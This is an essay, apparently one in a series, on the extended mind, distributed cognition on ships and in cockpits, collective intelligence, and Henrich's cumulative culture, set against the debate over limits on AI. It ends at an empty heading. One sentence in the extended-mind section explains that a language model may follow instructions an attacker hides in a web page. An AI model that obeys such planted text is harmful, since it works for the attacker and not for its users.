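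In "The Extended Mind", Andy Clark and David Chalmers conclude that when something outside the head does a job we would call thinking if it were done inside the head, it is part of the thinking. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

So far this concerns only mental processes. The second part of the argument, which the philosopher Brie Gertler considers more contentious, concerns beliefs:

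1. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there.
2. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, since people have many beliefs that they aren't thinking about.
3. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address, and goes there.
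4. The notebook entry explains Otto's trip in the same way that Inga's memory explains hers.
5. Unless there is some other important difference, Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and part of that belief was in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers find no important difference between Otto's notebook and Inga's memory. Otto could lose the notebook, but Inga could also lose a memory through drink or surgery. Otto has to read the entry, but they point out that the robot in the film *The Terminator* sees its memories as text in its field of view, and these are still memories.

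Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person could look up as a belief. Otto's case is clear because he rarely acts without checking the notebook when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and trusts it automatically. The information is also there because he accepted it earlier, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this last condition is necessary. They thought the internet would fail several of the conditions for most people. According to a footnote, their names are listed in order of how strongly they believe the thesis, with Clark first.

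### Whether a connection is enough

Richard Menary's collection *The Extended Mind* (2010) includes the best-known objection to counting tools as part of thinking, by Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa. They joke that a pencil must think that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that a thing can be connected to a thinker, and even be essential to the result, without being part of the thinking. The heart, for example, can't work for long without the lungs, but they aren't part of it.

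Adams and Aizawa therefore want a separate test for what counts as cognitive. They argue that brain states have meaning in their own right, while ink on paper means "53rd Street" only because people agree to read it that way. They also point out that human memory has patterns that notebooks lack, such as the tendency to remember the first and last items on a list best.

Clark replies that the test is whether the brain and the notebook together make up a system that does what memory does. He says he never claimed that a connection could turn a pencil into a thinker, and points out that a single neuron doesn't think either. He also argues that although the notebook's writing has its meaning by convention, so do the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram, and picturing one in your head is surely thinking.

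That answers the joke, but not the point about memory. Treating Otto and Inga as alike works for predicting which street they will walk to, but not for predicting what they will forget or what will happen if it rains on the notebook. The parity principle includes no rule for how detailed the comparison should be.

### Generative AI as part of a human mind

Clark has since applied his view to generative AI, such as language models and other systems that produce text or images. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that people by nature build "hybrid thinking systems" that combine brains with other resources. In an interview that Stephen Downes quotes, he says that outside information counts as part of someone's mind if it is well enough integrated with what the brain knows. He expects more personalised AI to make this routine.

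Clark also worries about people relying on online AI, which he told New Scientist makes them vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks. If he is right that tools can be part of the mind, losing a closely integrated AI service would be more like losing a memory than losing a convenience.

A chatbot fits the conditions that Otto's notebook meets rather badly, though. Otto wrote his entries himself, whereas a chatbot produces sentences that its user has never seen before. Otto also trusts his notebook automatically, but chatbots make mistakes, and the more a careful user checks the answers, the less the chatbot resembles the notebook. A store of the user's own notes that an AI system can search fits much better.

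Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose a separate category for what the chatbot does. They call it "midtended" because it falls between making what one intended and extending one's mind with a tool. An example might be a writer who starts a sentence and accepts the ending an AI suggests, because the writer chose the ending but didn't think of it.

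### The supports that software already has

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, ask whether a language model can itself be an extended system. They divided 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words, into passages and stored each passage with a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, a program converts the question into numbers in the same way, finds the closest passages, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can then use Clark's work in its answers without any change to its weights.

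Smart and colleagues conclude that this is not an extended AI system. One difference is that Otto decides when to look something up and writes his own entries, whereas here a separate program looks things up before the model starts to answer. Agents that search their own files and save notes for later are closer to Otto.

Software now offers some version of most of the supports in this section:

| What helps a person | What an AI agent can use | Where it falls short |
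| --- | --- | --- |
| Surroundings that are there to check | Files, databases and web pages | They contain only what someone or something has recorded |
| Results that show when a plan isn't working | Error messages and tests | Tests catch only the mistakes they cover |
| Quick trial moves, as in Tetris | Running code and undoing the changes | Some trials are slow, expensive or irreversible |
| A notebook | Saved notes and a way to search them | The agent has to find the right note and be able to trust it |

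Trial moves work well in Tetris because, as Kirsh and Maglio point out, the rotate key always has the same immediate effect. Much of programming is like this. An agent that isn't sure what a small piece of code does can run it and see the result in a second. But to find out whether a new way of training language models is better, it may have to train one, which can take weeks on thousands of chips. The agent's surroundings may therefore help it a great deal with writing code but much less with testing ideas about AI. For experiments in chemistry or biology, it also needs a robot or a person to handle the materials.

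An AI agent has a harder time than Otto judging what to trust. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe a tampered notebook entry. He might at least notice strange handwriting. A language model receives its instructions, its own notes and a stranger's web page in one stream of text, so it may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in the page.

### Where the AI ends and its setting begins

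In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott distinguishes a language model on its own from a product that combines one with tools such as a search engine or a way to run Python code. The product's success doesn't show what the model could do alone. Defenders of the embedding claim can therefore, with good reason, treat the achievements of AI agents as further evidence for their view.

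But tools are the part of the setting that an AI can most easily change. An agent that programs well can write a better search tool, and every copy of the agent can start using it the same day. Clark and Chalmers's argument might allow us to count the tool as part of the AI, so that the AI has improved itself and not only its setting, but its performance goes up by the same amount either way. So an AI's dependence on tools doesn't limit it much if it can make better ones.

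People can be part of an AI's setting too. Clark has described the human organism as the core of extended human thinking, and currently its most active part. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* proposes the reverse, with a machine at the centre and people as the outside resource. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* suggests this could be useful because people and machines are good at different things. An agent that asks a person to judge a design or run an experiment relies on that person somewhat as Otto relies on his notebook. It can't copy the person or make them work a thousand times faster, so dependence on people supports the limit claim better than dependence on tools does.

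## How crews and institutions solve problems that no member solves alone

A group can divide up a problem so that no member has to solve all of it. In *Cognition in the Wild*, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins (1995) described how the navigators of a US Navy ship he calls the *Palau* do this. He had planned to study how individual sailors think, and realised only after his first period at sea how much of the thinking was spread across the team.

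### Fixing a ship's position

In open water, one person usually does the navigating alone. Near a harbour the ship has less room to manoeuvre, and the calculations may be more than any individual can manage, as Hutchins (1993), in *Learning to navigate*, put it. A team of up to ten people then takes over and works out the position about every three minutes. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, set out the cycle, which starts with a signal over the intercom:

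| Who | What they do | What they pass on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship | Find three agreed landmarks through a sight and read the compass scale | A three-digit number for each landmark, by phone |
| Recorder | Writes the numbers in a log | The same numbers, spoken aloud |
| Plotter | Sets a protractor-like tool to each number and draws a line on the chart | A small triangle with the ship inside it |
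| Navigator and assistant | Interpret the chart and log, and supervise everyone else | Orders to the person steering |

Each number is a bearing, the direction from the ship to a landmark in degrees clockwise from north. If a lighthouse bears 090, it is due east, so the ship is somewhere on a line running due west from it. A second line crosses the first at a single point, which would be enough to locate the ship if nobody made mistakes. The crew uses a third line to check the other two. If all three readings are good, the lines form a tiny triangle, but a bad reading makes the triangle bigger. At two nautical miles from the landmark, a ten-degree misreading moves the line by about 640 metres.

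Nobody in this chain does any trigonometry, because the plotter finds the position by drawing. Hutchins argues that such tools replace a hard task with one that people find easy, rather than amplifying anyone's abilities. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier chapter by Hutchins, gives another example. To get the ship's speed in knots, navigators divide the number of yards it covers in three minutes by 100, so 1,500 yards gives 15 knots. This works because an hour contains 20 three-minute periods and a nautical mile is roughly 2,000 yards.

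*Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins's observational study of teams on several ships, found that the crews made a surprising number of mistakes but caught and corrected nearly all of them. The triangle exposes some of these mistakes. An overlap in experience, which nobody seems to have planned, exposes others. Sailors start by taking bearings and later move on to plotting, so the person who receives a number has usually done the job that produced it.

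Dividing the work also has drawbacks. A bearing taker can treat a reading as three digits without thinking about which way it points, so they may report a direction that makes no sense. When the crew is busy, people make more errors and have less attention to spare for each other's, and a correction may be no more than a complaint.

Much of the need for a team comes from human limits. One person can't stand on both sides of the ship at once, or take bearings and plot them quickly enough near land. A machine with several cameras and a fast processor would not have those limits, so it would not need a crew. It would still need landmarks and a chart, and would therefore depend on what earlier navigators and surveyors had worked out.

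### A procedure that nobody designed

On one trip into harbour, an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass, which had let the bearing takers read directions relative to true north. Without it, they could measure only the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow. To get the true bearing, someone had to add up that angle, the ship's heading from a magnetic compass and two corrections, one for the difference between magnetic and true north and one for the compass's own error. If the angle was 60 degrees, the heading 25 and the corrections 14 and 3, the true bearing was 102.

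That takes three additions for each landmark, or nine for a full position. But the heading and corrections are the same for all three landmarks while the ship holds its course. Adding those up first cuts the work to five additions, provided the crew agrees on who does which part.

Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, describes a team that had no plan and searched rather chaotically through different ways to calculate and share the work before settling into a stable arrangement. The result looked like the work of a good designer. Some of it did come from conscious thought, but Hutchins argues that the division of labour arose as individuals adapted to what they faced at each moment.

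This could happen if, say, the recorder had a spare second and added two of the numbers before passing them on. The plotter would finish the sum, which is easier than starting from scratch, and next time they would both do the same. Hutchins concludes that the organization discovered the solution before any of its members did. This need only mean that people were following the new procedure before any of them could have described it.

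This was a single incident, and the crew already had training, a chain of command and a good knowledge of each other's jobs. Still, the crew improved its own method without any member having the improved method in mind.

### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

An airliner has to extend panels on its wings as it slows down to land, because the wings would otherwise stop producing enough lift. Each wing setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight. Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, explains how the two pilots of an MD-80, a mid-sized jet, keep track of these speeds:

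1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, one pilot reads the plane's weight from a display. In Hutchins's example it is 121,600 pounds.
2. The pilot turns a booklet to the card for 122,000 pounds. It gives a minimum of 227 knots with the panels in and 177 with the front ones out, and a landing speed of 128 with everything fully extended.
3. The pilot puts the card where both of them can see it and reads out the speeds.
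4. Each pilot slides small markers, called speed bugs, around the edge of their own airspeed dial to match the card.
5. As the plane slows, the needle approaches a bug, and the pilot who is flying calls for the next wing setting.

The pilots look up what they need while they have time, and when they are busy they only have to check whether a needle is near a marker.

Another bug, colored orange, shows the target speed on the final approach. Its base covers about ten knots on the dial, so if the needle points at any part of the base, the plane is within five knots of the target. The pilots found this use for the base, which the designers never planned. An engineer who wrote the specifications for a similar dial on Boeing jets told Hutchins that they don't even give the base's width.

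Speed bugs store the speeds on the dials, so the pilots' job demands less memory, but the bugs don't improve the pilots' memories. Hutchins therefore thinks it is a mistake to call them memory aids, as people usually do, and says that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds. Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of one man's memory, whereas the cockpit's memory doesn't belong to either pilot.

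A sceptic could drop the word "remembers" and keep nearly everything useful in the account. It is useful because Hutchins studies the pilots and their equipment together, which makes certain mistakes easier to understand. For example, if a pilot picks the wrong card, both dials will show the same wrong speeds, so the way to catch the mistake is to compare the card with the weight display a few inches away. Someone who studied only the pilots' memories would miss both the mistake and the way to catch it.

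### Routine work and discovery

Button (1997), in *Book Review*, described *Cognition in the Wild* as effectively two books "uneasily moored alongside one another": an engaging study of navigation and a call for cognitive science to take over the study of social life. Hutchins later wrote that his book gave a "profoundly incomplete" answer to how cognitive abilities arise from people's interaction with their surroundings.

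The sociologist Bruno Latour, who reviewed the book alongside Keller and Bazerman, raised an objection that matters more for AI. A navigation crew applies methods that other people invented, so someone could accept everything Hutchins wrote about sailors and still think that inventors such as Galileo or the mapmaker Mercator did the hard part in their own heads. Latour answers that historians of science have found the same pattern in the work of inventors, and that whole communities and their instruments make discoveries.

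Latour goes too far when he concludes that individual minds don't make discoveries, because a discovery may need both a laboratory and an unusually able person in it. The *Palau* case doesn't settle this, since its crew discovered only a better way to divide addition among themselves. Research on cumulative culture and the collective brain offers better evidence about invention.

### How much the members' own ability matters

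Adding a much more intelligent AI to a group should, by itself, improve the group's results a lot if they depend mostly on how able the members are, but less if they depend mostly on how the members work together.

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first of two experiments, 40 groups of three worked on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. Psychologists find a similar pattern when individuals take many mental tests.

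The groups also played draughts against a computer. Their performance correlated at 0.52 with their scores on the collective factor, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, but at only 0.18 with their members' average intelligence. With 40 groups, the margins of error are wide. The first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.7, and the second from slightly below zero to almost 0.5.

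Across both experiments, the collective factor correlated at 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. It correlated more strongly with how well members read emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower (−0.41). Groups with more women scored higher (0.23), largely because women did better on the eyes test.

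Other researchers got very different results. In *Smart groups of smart people*, Bates and Gupta (2017) reported three studies in which individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no support for effects from turn-taking or the number of women. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The structure of group task performance*, reanalysed earlier data and thought the evidence for any general group factor was weak.

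In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies covering more than 5,000 people. They again found a general factor, and concluded that how a group collaborates predicts this factor better than the members' individual skill does. This is the largest body of evidence, but Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent confirmation. How well a group collaborates is also hard to measure separately from how well it does the task.

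The meta-analysis makes it unlikely that individual ability explains nearly everything, but how much it explains is still disputed. Most of the groups studied were also small and worked together briefly, without the training and specialised tools of a ship's crew. Even if collaboration matters more than ability, that doesn't limit AI, because developers can also change how AI systems work together.

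### Kasparov versus the World

The best-known case of one person beating a crowd is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, played online against thousands of people. They discussed the moves on a forum and voted on each one, with advice from four chess masters. Each side had a day per move, and Kasparov won after 62 moves and about four months.

Yudkowsky discusses this game in his reply to Chollet, which MIRI published. He takes it to show that beating a thousand brains working in parallel doesn't require a thousand times the processing power of one brain. He adds that humans often don't combine very efficiently, presumably because speech is slow and carries little information.

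Kasparov's win in one game against thousands of voters shows that a single brain can beat many. But the number of voters overstates their strength, because most were much weaker than Kasparov, and adding more weak players doesn't by itself make a team strong. Kasparov also drew on centuries of other people's chess knowledge, so he didn't win by his own thinking alone.

The game is much weaker evidence that humans combine badly. If the crowd had been exactly as good as Kasparov, and half of all games between equals are draws, he would still have won one game in four. If the crowd had been so much weaker that he would win nine games in ten, his victory would have been only 3.6 times as likely. A group can also be weaker than Kasparov without being inefficient. It is fairer to compare the crowd with its voters playing alone. Most of them would have lost long before move 62, so the crowd may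 have played better than nearly all of its members.

The game also doesn't show that slow speech was the problem. A chess move takes only a few characters to write down, and the players had a day to discuss each one. Communication may well have held them back, since nobody could read thousands of comments in that time. But the vote also counted a beginner's choice the same as a master's, which a faster connection wouldn't have changed.

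On the *Palau*, the bearing taker had to speak only three digits, because they gave the full result of the job. Chess is harder to divide this way. Players can each study a different line of play, but someone still has to compare the results and choose a move. How much communication a group needs therefore depends on the task and how the group divides it.

Hutchins simulated communities of small neural networks that had to interpret the same situation, and found that more communication was not always better. Networks that influenced each other strongly from the start could converge on the same interpretation before properly processing the evidence.

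Chollet also uses the difficulty of communication, but to argue that AI has limits. He writes that a brain with smarter parts will have more trouble coordinating them. Yudkowsky again points to how far humans surpassed chimpanzees, and he doubts that anyone can work out the limits of other kinds of computing from "squishy little brains yelling at each other". They both think communication holds groups back, but they disagree about whether the problem is human speech or something that affects any large system, and a chess game between humans can't show which of them is right.

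### One agent or a hundred

Chollet says believers in an intelligence explosion locate intelligence in individual agents. Yudkowsky replies that he doesn't see what the word "individual" adds. He thinks a computing system that pursues goals coherently has the same practical consequences for people outside it whether it is one agent or a hundred.

The navigation teams partly support his view. Seifert and Hutchins remark that someone who saw only a team's final output would not suspect that the team had made many errors. A captain who gets an accurate position every three minutes can steer by it without knowing how many people produced it. Hutchins goes further and treats the whole team as one cognitive system.

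If a crew with its charts and instruments can count as one system, so can a data centre full of AI agents that check each other's work. The other agents are part of each agent's setting unless we treat the whole group as the system. The claimed limit, that no single system can get far beyond its setting, therefore has little meaning until someone specifies where the system ends.

But Yudkowsky's answer works only if the system is coherent, which can depend on the number of agents. A hundred agents may disagree, repeat each other's work or pass on each other's mistakes. They may also keep working when one fails, as a ship's crew can.

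In *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the benefit of teamwork by dividing a team of AI agents' performance by the best that one agent can do with the same resources. If the team solves 60 problems and the single agent solves 50, the ratio is 1.2, and working together has helped. If the single agent solves 66, the ratio is about 0.9, and one agent would have made better use of the computing power. They also cite evidence that beyond a certain size, teams of AI agents can stop improving or get worse because they have too much information to process. If that holds for AI research, running a thousand copies of a capable model could speed up progress by much less than a thousand times, even though the copies don't have to rely on speech.

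## How culture builds knowledge that no individual could work out

The sailors on the *Palau* inherited their charts and methods of calculation from earlier navigators. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies cumulative culture, argues that many useful techniques are too complicated for any one person to have worked out, and that populations developed them as people copied each other over generations and kept what worked. If he is right, human achievements are weaker evidence of the power of a single brain than they seem. Whether this limits a machine depends on why individuals couldn't work these techniques out.

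### Explorers who starved where other people ate well

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior. The Yandruwandha people, who lived there, gave them fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers learned to gather and grind nardoo themselves and ate a lot of it, but they kept getting weaker, and both died. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers probably skipped the steps that make it safe. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

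Henrich uses this case and others like it in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. The explorers had normal human brains and better equipment than the people around them, but lacked local knowledge. The case is good evidence that intelligence can't replace such knowledge within a few months. It is weaker evidence about what the explorers could have worked out with several years and reliable food, since starving people can't survive many failed experiments.

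Even given time, a person might not work out how to make bitter cassava, a South American root that contains cyanide, safe to eat. Henrich described the problem to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*. Rinsing the root improves the taste and lets people eat it without falling ill at once, but the cyanide still harms them over the long run. South American peoples developed a long series of steps that makes it safe. When the plant reached Africa, the procedure didn't come with it, and people who ate badly processed cassava suffered from goitre and cyanide poisoning.

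If an intelligent cook dropped a step that takes hours, the food might taste the same and nobody would be ill that week. The cook could easily conclude, wrongly, that the step was a waste of time.

### Copying without understanding

Henrich's explanation starts from the fact that people, including young children, prefer to learn from those who are healthy and successful. Suppose one household happens to process its cassava more thoroughly than the others. Its members are healthier and raise more children. Neighbours notice that the family is doing well and copy many of its habits, including how it processes cassava, without needing to know which habit makes the difference.

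Patel doubted that this could work when the benefit is small, as with spices that slow the growth of microbes in food. Henrich replied that small advantages also spread, as they do in natural selection, but might take a thousand years. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose a tenth of households use a better recipe, and the next generation is 10% more likely to copy one of them than any other household. The ratio of users to non-users then rises by 10% per generation, so it takes about 46 generations, or 1,150 years, for nine-tenths of households to adopt the recipe. If the next generation is instead twice as likely to copy a household that uses the recipe as one that doesn't, it takes six or seven generations.

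The process wastes effort, because people also copy habits that do nothing. It also encourages them to leave a good technique alone. Researchers asked Hadza bow makers in Tanzania how their bows work and found, according to Henrich, that they understood some of the mechanics but not the importance of how the wood compresses. They had never tried other materials. People often explain such practices by saying they are the custom. Henrich thinks this answer is reasonable, because almost any change to a good technique makes it worse. Many improvements start as mistakes.

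Psychologists call the accumulation of improvements the *ratchet effect*, after the mechanism that lets a wheel turn forward but not back. Each generation starts from what the previous one achieved. Improvements accumulate only if people copy accurately enough for each one to survive until someone adds another.

### Toddlers and apes

Other animals copy each other too, but their cultures accumulate very little. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether humans are better than apes at thinking in general or mainly at learning from and understanding others. They gave the same 16 kinds of task to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Children that age can talk but haven't learned to read or do written arithmetic.

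The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks involving space, quantities and causes, and far better on social tasks. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task.

| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
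| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from a noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |

The children far outperformed the apes at learning from a demonstration, but each participant had only three trials. The demonstrator was always human, which may have helped the children. Herrmann and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the apes had grown up around people and were bolder than the children around strangers and new objects.

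A more serious difficulty is that the children beat both ape species at three of the four tasks about causes. Herrmann and colleagues accept that what distinguishes humans may be a general ability to understand hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. The children were also near the start of their development, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. The study therefore shows that the social advantage comes early, but it can't show that culture accounts for everything adults later do better than apes.

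This affects Yudkowsky's point that humans far surpassed chimpanzees even though both depend on their surroundings. If the human brain's main advantage was learning from others, much of the gap opened over thousands of generations, as knowledge accumulated. A single human living among chimpanzees might not have achieved much. But Yudkowsky can answer that the brain still had to change first, and that this change eventually made an immense difference.

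### How a population can lose a skill

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) presents a mathematical model of when copying improves a skill and when it lets the skill decay. Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and canoes of sewn bark.

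The Tasmanians' ancestors had made some of the missing tools. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago, while stone tools became somewhat finer. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, so he looks for the cause in how many people were learning from each other.

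In the model, N people practise a skill, such as making nets, and the next generation of learners all try to copy the most skilled person. Two numbers describe how well they do:

- α is the copying loss. The most likely result of copying is a level of skill α below the expert's.
- β is the spread of attempts. When β is large, learners' results differ widely, and a few surpass the expert through luck or a successful experiment.

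Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. This curve has two convenient properties. Its average is 0.577β above its most likely value, and the best of N people is expected to be β ln N above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The change over one generation then follows in three steps:

1. The expert starts β ln N above the average of the current generation.
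2. The average learner ends up α − 0.577β below the expert.
3. The new average therefore differs from the old one by β ln N − (α − 0.577β).

Rearranged, this is Henrich's equation:

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Imperfect copying lowers average skill, while a larger population raises it because the best member is likely to be more skilled. Henrich shows that if people sometimes copy their parents and otherwise copy the expert, average skill changes more slowly, but the population size at which the two effects balance stays the same.

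That break-even population is where the two effects cancel, at N = e^(α/β − 0.577).

| α/β | Learners needed to keep the skill from declining |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | about 4 |
| 4 | about 31 |
| 7 | about 616 |
| 8 | about 1,670 |
| 9 | about 4,550 |

An extended family could keep up a skill with a ratio of 2, but one with a ratio of 7 needs more than 600 learners. Each one-point increase in the ratio multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7. Population size has a much weaker effect, since ten times as many learners offset an increase in copying loss of only 2.3β. A community that finds a better way to teach may therefore gain more than one that doubles in size.

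Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners for a typical skill, after leaving out children, older people and the sex that didn't practise it. That is enough to maintain skills with an α/β ratio of up to about 7.4. With 4,000 learners, the limit would be nearly 8.9. A skill with a ratio of 8 would slowly improve among 4,000 learners but decay among 1,000, while an easy skill would improve in both groups. This fits the loss of bone tools while stone tools improved. But Henrich didn't measure α or β for any real tool, so the model shows only that the loss could have happened this way.

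Variation is also useful in the model, because if everyone copied perfectly, α and β would both be zero and the skill would never change. A computer program can be duplicated without loss, but a population of identical copies would still need some source of new attempts.

### The dispute over Tasmania and population size

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up certain tools because they no longer needed them. Grease and ochre on the skin may have kept them warm enough without fitted clothing, and seals may have been a better source of food than fish. Henrich replies that the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a similar but colder place and also hunted seals. Yet they had sewn capes, fishing nets, harpoons and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps and seven tools to make. Their population was at least twice Tasmania's, and they had contact with larger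 groups to the north.

Another explanation is bad luck. In a small population, the only people who know a skill may die before they teach it. Henrich objects that chance losses should sometimes be reversed, since people on a cool island would surely think of warm clothing again within three thousand years. In his model, people may reinvent a tool many times and lose it each time because too few learn it well.

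The comparison with Tierra del Fuego makes it less likely that climate explains everything, but it doesn't show that population size was the cause, because the two places also differed in many other ways, including their animals, plants and history. The evidence of loss is also partly disputed. Henrich cites a suggestion that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished there. He answers that his argument doesn't depend on fishing, since many other tools were missing.

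Andersson and Read (2016) point out in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity* that Henrich's equation describes how well people practise one skill of fixed difficulty, while his conclusion is about which skills a society loses. To draw that conclusion from the equation, Henrich has to assume that the Tasmanians had skills close to the limit of what their earlier population could maintain. If their hardest skill had a ratio of 6, for example, it would need only about 230 learners, and a fall from 4,000 to 1,000 would do no harm.

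Andersson and Read also doubt that a skill stays equally hard to copy as people get worse at it. A badly made bone point may be simpler and so easier to copy. In that case α falls as the skill declines, and the tool may survive in a cruder form. They conclude that population size can't be the main cause of cultural complexity, though it may be one of several.

Krist Vaesen and colleagues go further in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argue that Henrich's model and a later one link population to culture only under implausible conditions, and that the predictions conflict with the archaeological and anthropological evidence. One doubtful condition in Henrich's derivation is that every learner finds and copies the most skilled person in the population. If learners don't do this, a larger population still has a better expert, but most people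 may never learn from them.

Surveys of living and recent societies give mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones, even after accounting for the risk of food shortages. An earlier comparison of 34 hunter-gatherer groups found no such relationship, which is awkward for Henrich because the Tasmanians were hunter-gatherers. The farming result also has other possible explanations, since a larger population may need more elaborate tools to feed itself from the same land, and better tools may allow a population to grow.

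So Tasmania is weak evidence for any general law about how many people a group needs to make progress. The simpler point about copying is better supported, since a group can't build on a technique it fails to pass on.

### Larger groups in the laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can choose the size of the groups. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, which Science News Explores described in *Bigger groups make better tools*. Players watched demonstrations of how to make an arrowhead and a fishing net. The net earned more but was harder to make. In each of 15 rounds, players chose one to build, then saw the others' scores and could study one other player's design step by step. Larger groups were more likely to still be making nets at the end, and they also improved the arrowhead.

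Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. They compared each group's result with the result expected for its number of players, because a group of 16 has more people who might keep making nets than a pair does. Derex and colleagues (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, answered that this comparison used the wrong baseline. They estimated that a player alone would have an 80% chance of making only arrowheads by the end, so the chance that nobody in a group makes nets is 0.8 raised to the power of the number of players.

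| Players in a group | Groups with nobody making nets at the end | Expected from chance alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 of 15 (53%) | 64% |
| 4 | 5 of 12 (42%) | 41% |
| 8 | 2 of 12 (17%) | 17% |
| 16 | 1 of 12 (8%) | 3% |

The results are close to what chance alone would produce. Players in larger groups were a little more likely to make nets, but the difference was small enough to be random. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a larger group is less likely to lose a rare skill, because someone probably still has it, but it doesn't show that being in a larger group made anyone more able.

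Other experiments varied how many people each learner could copy. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi had chains of people solve jigsaw puzzles, each learning from those before. Performance improved along the chain when learners had three people to copy, but not when they had one. In 2019, Nicolas Fay and colleagues found the reverse with 543 people making paper planes. Flight distance improved when each person saw one earlier plane, but not when they saw two or four, even though the best plane they could copy was then better. The researchers suspect that people had too much to keep in mind and didn't reliably pick the best design.

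The planes also improved about as much when one person kept making new ones alone. For a task like that, a chain of people may do little more than divide the practice among themselves.

How closely a group's members are connected can matter as much as the group's size. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, argue that too much contact slows innovation, because everyone adopts the first decent solution and nobody develops the alternatives. Their example is electric cars, which made up more than a third of the cars built in the United States in 1900. Ford's Model T then beat them on price and range, and they largely vanished from American roads for a century. In a laboratory game, partially connected groups found complex solutions that fully connected groups of the same size never reached.

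### A wheel that got faster

The cassava story depends on people improving something they don't understand. Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested whether people can do this in 2019. They built a wheel that rolled down a sloping one-metre track and had a movable weight on each of its four spokes. The wheel goes faster if the weights are close to the axle, and also if its centre of mass starts high, according to the CNRS, the French national research organisation. These aims partly conflict, because raising the centre of mass means moving a weight outwards.

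Students were arranged in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, then passed their last two arrangements and the resulting speeds to the next student in the chain. Afterwards, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

On the last attempt, wheels built by the first students in the chains averaged 124 metres an hour, and those built by the fifth averaged 146. The fastest possible speed was about 154. But the fifth students understood the wheel no better than the first, as both groups got about four and a half out of ten predictions right.

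In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Most of the theories were irrelevant or covered only one of the two factors. Students who inherited a theory about the weights' distance from the axle mostly tried compact, balanced wheels and learned less about the centre of mass. A wrong or partial explanation can therefore stop people from noticing what it leaves out.

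The result supports Henrich's claim that improvement doesn't require understanding. It doesn't show that the chain found something no individual could have found, because no one was given all 25 attempts alone. The students also had an advantage over the first cassava farmers. They saw an exact speed after every run, and improvement takes much less insight with such clear feedback.

### Pinker's case for individual reasoning

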